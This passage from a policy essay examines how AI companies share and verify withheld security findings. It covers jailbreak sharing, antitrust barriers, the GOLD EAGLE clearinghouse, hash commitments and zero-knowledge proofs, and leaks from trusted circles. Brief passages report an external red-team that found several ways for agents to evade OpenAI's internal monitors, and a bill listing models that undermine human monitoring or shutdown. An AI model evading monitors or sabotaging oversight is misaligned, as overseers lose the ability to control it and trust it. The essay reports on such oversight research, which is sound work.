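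Free-riding might explain some of this, because an earlier audit had found that most participants took indicators without contributing any. But much of the fall in volume came when one major federal contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving its data into the service. The auditors also criticised the agency for having no plan to recruit and keep contributors. A forum of six companies could have the same problem, since a channel that relies on one big contributor can collapse when that contributor leaves.

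The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of their value. A million malicious web addresses with no explanation may help less than one paragraph about a new technique. Meserole urged Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume" and to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. According to ProMarket, there are still plans for an ISAC devoted to AI that would spread warnings about AI security across critical industries.

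### How antitrust law discourages sharing

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that share details of a jailbreak so both can fix it are very unlikely to break that law. The greater risk comes from commercial information shared along with those details. If an engineer at one company mentions that the fix will delay a launch until March, and the other company then delays its own launch, a lawyer for their customers could argue that the two companies had agreed to delay their launches.

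The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*, the agencies advised businesses to check the statutes and case law themselves, and opened an inquiry into replacement guidance in February 2026. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, while a jailbreak can spread in days.

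According to Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, and busy researchers often don't bother to ask for permission. Sharing is even harder for small companies, which have fewer lawyers.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a barrier to legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Some companies remained nervous because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which included an antitrust exemption. Like the rest of the act, the exemption doesn't clearly cover AI risks.

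Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or help each other in good faith to reduce listed AI risks. These include models helping with chemical, biological and cyber weapons, hostile countries copying models, and models undermining people's ability to monitor or shut them down. Evidence of a model sabotaging its users' oversight would fit fairly comfortably under the bill, though it fits badly into CUI and CISA 2015.

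If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the action had any other purpose. It would also need controls to stop staff from using a rival's information for anything else. The bill doesn't let companies use information sharing as a cover for fixing prices, dividing up markets or organising boycotts.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. As written, its list of forbidden conduct covers only information sharing, so the main protections against abuse of these agreements would be the "exclusive purpose" test and the department's power to seek an injunction. The department would have to refuse records requests for the notices. If Merrow and Calder agreed to hold back a model for six months, their customers might never learn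 about the agreement or the reason for the delay.

Supporters see joint delay as the bill's most useful feature, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that continue. The Just Security article makes this case well, though its writers had developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

### The lawsuit and the narrow waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

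*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The case concerns a slowdown, not shared jailbreaks, but it still matters to the Forum's members because private plaintiffs brought it, and federal guidance can't stop them from suing. If the case gets far enough, the subscribers' lawyers could also demand the companies' messages to each other, a risk an engineer would consider before emailing a rival.

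There are good arguments against a waiver. Altman's remark and the Forum's first year suggest that existing law probably allows most of what the companies need to repair flaws. A waiver might also protect anticompetitive conversations. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and an exemption for joint delays would make it harder for customers and smaller rivals to challenge a cartel in court.

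The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to write and easier to withdraw if companies abused it, but it can't block private lawsuits as the 2015 law did.

A waiver also wouldn't remove the incentive to free-ride. In the example above, even if legal certainty cut the cost of sharing from $0.5 million to nothing, each company would pay $4 million if both shared, and Calder would still pay only $3 million if it took Merrow's findings and kept its own. The companies cite antitrust law as the main obstacle, and some of their lawyers surely believe it, but Just Security conceded that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold them back. Legal changes would help most with problems that companies already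 want to solve together, such as copying.

An exemption for sharing jailbreaks should be separate from one for joint delays. A law that covered only sharing and fixing flaws would be much harder to abuse, and Congress could pass it without deciding whether AI companies should be able to slow down together.

### GOLD EAGLE

The government announced its own clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July 2026. The June executive order that led to the classified hacking benchmark also directed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software vulnerabilities, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs.

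GOLD EAGLE serves a different purpose from the Forum. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models can now find in large numbers. The flaw that GPT-6 Astra found in an open-source database while Irregular was testing the model is the sort that belongs there. A jailbreak of Merrow's chatbot doesn't obviously belong, but the same officials would be interested in one that made the chatbot find such flaws for criminals.

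The clearinghouse can ask companies to repair flaws but mostly can't order them to. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with existing federal programmes. Anthropic was expected to take part. The White House didn't name the open-source groups or infrastructure companies involved.

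The security of the data matters most. A central list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Contributors need to know who can read the list before they add to it, and Homeland Security's older service lost a major contributor over this kind of concern. The terms of participation and the legal basis were also undisclosed, so Protect Democracy asked for them in its lawsuit.

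In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown. They did think GOLD EAGLE could help organisations decide which repairs to make first, which is a more modest but valuable job. For example, a hospital with two technicians and 400 outstanding software updates needs to know which five are most urgent.

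GOLD EAGLE's reliance on CISA 2015 is another weakness, because the law keeps lapsing. A company that joins can't be sure its next report will have the same protection as its last, and a senior official admitted that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

### Who is left outside

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Universities and most start-ups can't meet that requirement.

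A small developer outside the Forum may not learn about a jailbreak until it is published, when attackers learn about it too. The developer may be worse off than if the Forum didn't exist, because once the six members have repaired a flaw, criminals who still want to use it will look for companies that haven't heard of it. Small developers are also the least likely to find the flaw on their own, since they tend to have fewer testers.

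Academics without access to the members' jailbreak repositories lose the chance to look for patterns across companies. Six companies that compete for the same customers are also likely to neglect some questions, such as whether the whole industry's approach to filtering is sound. Researchers who see only the published jailbreaks are studying a sample that the companies chose.

The Forum favors a narrow circle mainly because it makes sharing more useful. It argues in its brief that the agreement works because it brings together the teams building the repairs and gives them information they can act on. A broad mandate produces too much low-value material and leaves nobody clearly responsible for acting on it. Members also have to trust each other, which is easier among six companies than among sixty. The free-riding example also supports a narrow circle, since a small group can more easily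 notice a member that never contributes.

These are good reasons to keep working prompts among a few companies, but they don't justify keeping everything there. A start-up that runs its own model could act on a description of the technique just as Calder did, and the members would lose little by sharing that description once they had repaired their products.

In February, the Forum announced a pilot for sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was exploring how to share with governments. It also wants to give others in the field safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Starting with frontier developers makes sense for the members, because those companies have the most to offer in return, but it leaves the companies with the weakest defences waiting longest.

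Sharing with governments would again raise the problems of records requests and export rules. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on both, as well as on antitrust. CAISI or UK AISI could partly make up for the Forum's narrow membership by passing warnings to smaller developers, which have no seat there and little to offer in exchange for one. A small developer would need to name a person to receive the warnings and promise not to spread them, but it shouldn't have to report a flaw of its own first.

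Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning a standards organisation modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The plan is based on a proposal by Hassabis for an industry-funded group that would test powerful models before release. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Gomez's objection applies more directly to this plan than to the sharing of jailbreaks, because a company outside the group would have to accept rules written by its biggest competitors.

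## Having a withheld finding checked by outsiders

Calder could test Merrow's jailbreak because Merrow sent it the technique. Everyone else has only Merrow's word for whether the flaw existed, how bad it was and when Merrow found it. Merrow can give them better evidence without sharing the technique. The methods differ mainly in how much the checker sees, from nothing to the company's internal records.

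### Publishing a digest

In a hash commitment, Merrow publishes a hash of its finding, called a digest, and shows checkers the finding itself only when that is safe. Anyone can quickly compute a hash with a standard function such as SHA-256, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the text from the digest or to find two texts with the same digest.

Suppose Merrow learns on 2 March that its filters fail in 12 of 30 attempts, and wants to be able to prove later what it knew:

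1. Merrow writes down the finding in its final wording.
2. A computer generates a random string of 128 bits, which takes 32 characters to write out.
3. Merrow puts the random string in front of the finding and computes the digest of the two together: digest = SHA-256(random string + finding).
4. It publishes the 64-character digest somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
5. After the repair, it publishes the finding and the random string.
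6. Anyone can now repeat step 3. If the result matches the digest in the newspaper, the finding is word for word what Merrow had in March.

The random string stops people from guessing the finding. Suppose a journalist knows that Merrow always writes "The filters failed in X of 30 attempts". X has only 31 possible values, so without the random string the journalist could compute all 31 digests and see which one matched. A random four-digit number wouldn't help much, because 31 × 10,000 is only 310,000 digests, which a laptop can compute in about a second. But a 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

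The digest proves that Merrow had this exact text by the date of publication, but not that the text is true, since Merrow could have made up the failure rate. Merrow could also cheat by publishing 31 digests, one for each possible result, and later revealing only the most flattering result. Or it could never reveal anything. Merrow should therefore publish one digest, announce when it will reveal the contents, and leave a copy of the finding and the random string with somebody who will publish them if it doesn't.

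Merrow could also make a separate digest, with its own random string, for each part of the finding. It could then reveal the failure rate in April and keep the working prompts sealed for years. Ralph Merkle, whose paper Xerox held back, invented a way to combine many such digests into one.

### Proving a claim without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without showing why. Suppose Ana claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her number is 10, because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. She can convince Ben without telling him the number:

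1. Ana picks a random number, say 6, and squares it. She sends Ben the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 36.
2. Ben tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Ana reveals the 6, and Ben checks that its square is 36.
4. If it lands tails, Ana multiplies the 6 by her secret number and reveals only the result, 60. Ben squares 60 to get 3,600, which leaves a remainder of 58. He then multiplies 36 by 23 to get 828, which also leaves 58, so the answer is right.
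5. They start again with a new random number.

Ben never learns anything useful about the 10. On heads he sees a random number, and on tails he sees the secret multiplied by a random number he doesn't know. Anyone who could answer both questions about the same 36 could divide 60 by 6 to get the secret, so someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or tails but not both. Someone bluffing passes one round half the time, and 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts. With numbers this small, Ben could find the 10 by trying every number up to 76, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

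Someone with a security finding can write a program that examines a finding and outputs yes or no, and then prove that the program outputs yes for their own finding. Outsiders can read the program but not the finding.

Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that Google used a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose in March 2026. Its researchers had found a better way for a future quantum computer to break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. They thought publishing the algorithm was too risky, so they published a proof that they had it. They claimed that the algorithm needed 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a little over two million basic operations called Toffoli gates. Experts had previously thought the attack would take at least 20 times as many qubits. The record in July 2026 was just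 under 100 logical qubits, so nobody could run the attack.

The proof had a flaw. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that the same system would also "prove" false claims, including the impossible claim that an attacker could break the encryption with no Toffoli gates. Google corrected the proof in mid-April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Other experts could tell from the claim that a big improvement was possible and roughly how big it was, which is useful to know before starting a search.

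This method suits cryptography much better than jailbreaks. To prove that a secret prompt gets past Merrow's filters, the university lab would need a program that runs the whole chatbot, and proving a computation that large takes far more computing power than running it. The program would also have to judge whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. Nobody can use the method to show that a search for flaws was thorough.

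A live demonstration is often simpler. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code. The finder doesn't have to share the code, because an outsider can create a new key pair, publish only the public key, and wait for the finder to send back the secret key.

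Green explained that someone who finds a small mathematical improvement to an attack can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But human experts still have to read the theorem closely, because a computer can correctly verify a theorem that doesn't mean what its author thinks. The mistake in Google's system was similar, since the proof procedure didn't establish quite what people thought it did.

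### Tests by a rival

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published their results on the same day in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* noted that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its finding about o3 is more believable than if OpenAI had announced it.

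The tests could check how the models behaved, but not a finding that a company had kept to itself. They also came too late to affect any of the models' releases. A rival with early access could do more, but few companies would want a competitor to study an unreleased product. A company could instead ask a neutral group of experts to look.

### Experts who read the whole finding

In November 2026 Anthropic had outside cryptographers check a finding before publishing it. Its unreleased models had found a new attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic gave its results to several cryptographers. Two weeks later it published them, and the cryptographers published their own assessment the same day.

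The cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG launched amid online rumours about AI breakthroughs. Its 21 members, mostly academics, serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was reassuring about the current standards. Against them, the new attack takes far more computation than the best attacks already known. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a number with 302 digits) would be nowhere near enough. The attack matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than experts had believed when the standards are scaled up in a certain way. The group expected others to improve the attack.

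In this review, the group caught a likely misreading before it spread. A headline about AI attacking the next generation of encryption could have persuaded companies to put off adopting it, and the group recommended that they continue adopting it. Anyone could then check the group's work, because the papers were public. Ryan, who had found the hole in Google's proof, explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the new algorithms don't break lattice cryptography.

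CIRG also asked AI companies to share which systems they had attacked without success and how hard they had tried. Companies rarely publish failed attacks, but a system that has resisted a determined attack deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested.

### METR and the redacted evidence

METR, the independent evaluator, has had much deeper access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal company data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, it estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

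Before METR published the assessment on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That is a serious reason, because if a particular way of using AI in research doubles a company's pace, competitors who read a description of it would copy it within weeks.

But readers can't check the estimate, because they can't see most of what persuaded METR. They have to rely on METR's competence and honesty, and trust that Anthropic redacted only what would help competitors.

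METR doesn't appear to have simply repeated what Anthropic wanted. In a separate review, it judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the announcement.

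A few additions would make a redacted review easier to trust. METR could describe each redaction in general terms and say whether it agreed that the passage was dangerous. A second reviewer could read the full version and report whether the conclusion followed. METR could also publish a cryptographic hash of the unredacted report, so that when Anthropic released the report in a few years, anyone could check that it hadn't been changed.

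Outsiders with deep access can also find problems they wouldn't have known to ask about. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards during training. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

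### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators have reviewed each other confidentially since the early 1980s through INPO, the industry body whose reports were at issue in the Critical Mass case. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to watch people work, interview managers and grade the plant. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room because they work in control rooms themselves.

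The public doesn't see the grades, but the people with the power to act on them do. *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the BP oil spill, examines INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It describes how INPO showed each utility's grade to a room full of the industry's chief executives, so those with poor grades had to sit there while competitors and friends read them. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

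This worked better on some companies than on others. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. INPO then pressed the owner's board directly, and the top executives left in 1988. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the case. Its title refers to why the companies cooperate, which is that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

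AI companies have a similar reason to worry about each other's accidents, but they compete much more directly. When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer on loan from an Ohio utility couldn't use what he learned at a Pennsylvania utility to win its customers. If Calder's engineers spent two weeks inside Merrow, they would come back with ideas Calder could use. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent staff who don't work for any developer.

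INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies that ignored a bad grade would have much less to fear, at least in the United States.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, working separately, had discovered flaws in encryption methods that internet users rely on. Both made their discoveries during tests of models they had not yet released. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

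These findings are separate from the lattice attack, which concerned the new standards. The withheld findings concern cryptography that people use now.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relayed an Axios report that private talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. According to that report, the companies hadn't broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it's unclear whether all of them did.

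The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A weakness that nobody can exploit today therefore still matters for a message that has to stay secret for ten years.

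Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030.

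The NCSC's confirmation is useful because the agency has expert mathematicians and had no stake in either company's reputation. But it had learned of the discovery from the NSA, its American partner, through classified channels, and it isn't clear whether its staff worked through the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA's account.

By 6 December, outsiders still couldn't judge most of what they would need to know to decide how worried to be:

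| Question | What the public had to go on |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are affected? | No official answer. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised assuming that both of the main systems used on the web, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected |
| Are they weakened or broken? | No official answer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he considered reliable that a common elliptic curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people |
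| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that it might not |
| Did the two companies find the same weakness? | They said only that they found weaknesses separately |
| Did the NSA already know? | Only people with access to classified information can tell |

Most of these clues come from *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* by Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher. Soghoian complained that NIST (2026), which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had posted only a short statement that named no algorithms. The rumours made Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunge, and a US official reassured the public that "the world is not ending", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a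 rushed migration that could take down important systems.

The companies had good reason to withhold the method, because millions of systems still use the affected cryptography and replacing it will take years. In July, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It could do so because neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

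Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. A bank that has to replace its encryption in stages needs to know which part to replace first. Naming an algorithm would narrow an attacker's search, but the NSA's guidance had already narrowed it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance told operators to find and remove several specific encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Valsorda based his inference on that guidance, and foreign intelligence agencies can read it just as carefully, so withholding the names may have confused defenders more than it slowed attackers.

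The companies could have published a digest of each finding on 5 December with almost no effort, and historians could later have confirmed what the companies knew that day. A live demonstration was probably impossible, because the companies hadn't broken anything. A zero-knowledge proof would have required them to state what they were proving, and a claim like "we can break this curve in so many steps" contains the information they were withholding. Many zero-knowledge systems also rely on elliptic curves, so the companies would have needed one that doesn't.

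Outside experts were the best option, since CIRG had assessed the lattice results within two weeks. Some may already have seen the withheld findings. Soghoian believed that the people who knew were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. But a review doesn't help the public if the reviewers can't mention it. Five respected cryptographers could have announced that they had read the findings, agreed they were valid and thought ordinary people had years to prepare. That would have revealed little more than the companies and the NCSC had already announced, and many people would have found it easier to believe.

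Two competing companies each found weaknesses, and two governments took the findings seriously, so outsiders have indirect evidence that the findings are not simply one company's mistake. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read their statements as strongly suggesting that they don't see the threat as imminent. But if two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could too, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones. Secrecy may therefore protect the method for less time than the migration takes.

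### Who the reviewers depend on

A reviewer who has seen everything is useful only to the extent that they are free to report what they found. In the cryptography case, the NSA advised on disclosure, but its job includes breaking codes, so it might prefer that some weaknesses stay unrepaired. Nobody has shown that this conflict affected its advice, and it publicly pushed for a faster migration. But academics who distrust the agency would find its assurances easier to accept if someone without that conflict had confirmed them.

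One member of CIRG works at IBM Research and another is affiliated with the venture capital firm a16z. The group lists these affiliations, which lets readers look for conflicts of interest. METR, like the government institutes, needs companies to invite it back. Nuclear plants couldn't choose a gentler reviewer than INPO, since every American nuclear operator belonged to it.

Reviewers also depend on the company's own staff, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

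The three dispute this. They accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

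Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the messages and the investigation are private. Both could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information by telling a reviewer something the reviewer needed to know. A company is entitled to such rules, since information can leak from a reviewer's laptop too, and it can't let each employee decide what to share. But if the rules are vague, cautious employees will tell reviewers very little, whether or not the company intended that.

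METR published its critical review of OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the announcement, so the firings didn't stop METR from reporting unflattering results. It isn't clear whether the disputed communications concerned that review. Outsiders can't know what other employees have since decided not to mention.

A company could avoid much of this by agreeing on rules with the reviewer in advance. The agreement could list the subjects that staff may discuss freely, name someone who answers borderline questions within a day, and protect employees who share too much in good faith. If the company then disciplined someone for talking to the reviewer, the reviewer could ask for the reasons and report publicly whether the company gave them.

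## Choosing how many people to let in

Each outsider who reads a withheld finding might catch a mistake in it, but might also leak it. When the university lab weighed the benefit of sharing against the chance of a leak, it treated the size of its trusted circle, 40 people, as fixed. A simple model with illustrative numbers can help choose that size.

### A model of reviewers and leaks

Suppose a finding contains one error, and each reviewer independently has probability *q* of catching it. Then *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Likewise, if each reviewer independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

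The table uses *q* = 0.3, *p* = 0.01, and a loss of 100 for a missed error. The expected loss is the chance of a missed error times 100, plus the chance of a leak times the loss from a leak.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone catches the error | Chance that someone leaks | Expected cost if a leak costs 100 | Expected cost if a leak costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 71 | 80 |
| 4 | 76% | 4% | 28 | 63 |
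| 10 | 97% | 10% | 12 | 98 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18% | 18 | 182 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 63 | 634 |

The best number of reviewers is ten if a leak would do as much harm as missing the error, and four if it would do ten times as much. The tenth reviewer has a 1.2% chance of being the first to catch the error and a 0.9% chance of being the first to leak. For the eleventh, the chance of being the first to catch the error drops to 0.85%, slightly below the chance of being the first to leak.

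The exact number of reviewers matters less than a sensible guess about the harm from a leak. If a leak does ten times as much harm as the error, four reviewers are best, three or five are nearly as good, and ten are worse than one.

### What breaks the model

Reviewers with the same training tend to check the same things. Suppose a fifth of errors are of a kind that nobody in the circle would notice, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any other error. Ten reviewers then have a 78% chance of catching a given error, and adding similar reviewers could never raise that above 80%. An eleventh from the same background adds 0.7 percentage points, while one from another field, who has a 30% chance of noticing either kind of error, adds 6.7. If both pose the same risk of a leak, the reviewer from another field is a much better choice.

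The chance of a leak depends heavily on the least secure recipient. If nine careful people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a finding and a tenth, who keeps the file on an unprotected laptop, has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 14%, compared with 4.4% without the tenth person. These figures assume that leaks are independent. If everyone reads the finding on one server, a single break-in exposes it no matter how few people have accounts.

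The risk of a leak also grows with time. If ten people each have a 1% chance of leaking every month, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 5% over two weeks and 70% over a year. In the first few weeks, reviewers probably catch most of what they will ever catch, so the later months add risk but very little scrutiny.

The harm from a leak usually shrinks over the same period, as people repair the flaw or others discover it. A flaw can also lose its value to hackers suddenly. An analyst quoted in The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China* said attackers' advantage is gone by the time a flaw is public, so they rush to use it first. AI may be shortening that period. Fortune (2026) reported that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

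### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft has run a confidential circle of this kind, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), since 2008. Member security companies sign a nondisclosure agreement and learn about flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the fixes come out. Attackers study each fix to work out what flaw it repairs, so the early notice gives defenders a head start.

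In March 2012, code demonstrating an attack on Windows' remote desktop feature appeared online within hours of Microsoft's patch. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised his own code in it. The file contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Microsoft (2012) confirmed that it had sent details to MAPP members in advance and said customers who had installed the patch were safe. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement.

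In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software, which hackers then attacked around the world.

The 2025 case was more serious, and its cause is still unclear. That spring, researchers at a hacking competition in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and privately told Microsoft how. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but the attacks had begun the day before. Three hacking groups based in China used the same flaws at almost the same time. The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

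Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro believed that a MAPP member had leaked the details. He said members are first notified two weeks before the patches are released, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Chinese law gives his theory some support, because since 2021 it has required companies and researchers to report any vulnerability they find to a government ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese member might therefore have to choose between obeying the law and keeping its agreement with Microsoft.

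But nobody has publicly confirmed a leak. The competition had already shown publicly that SharePoint could be broken into, which gave hackers a reason to look for flaws. One of the groups may have been attacking SharePoint since April through other flaws. Microsoft's spokesman told Bloomberg that there were several working theories.

Microsoft released roughly 200 monthly sets of patches between MAPP's launch and July 2025, and the public knows of one confirmed leak and two suspected ones from that period. On those figures, members leaked in 0.5% to 1.5% of months. That rate is low for a programme with at least a dozen members from China alone, but it leaves out any leaks that nobody noticed. The average is also misleading because all three cases involve members from one country.

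Microsoft responded by changing what members get instead of expelling everyone from China. In July 2025 it stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that make them report flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Under Microsoft's current rules, those members get general information six hours before the fixes are released. Other new members get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones get it five days ahead. A small invited group helps test the guidance. Customers of the Chinese firms may now get protection later.

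### Unauthorised access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions early access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, described the partner and vendor environments as secure, with strong access controls.

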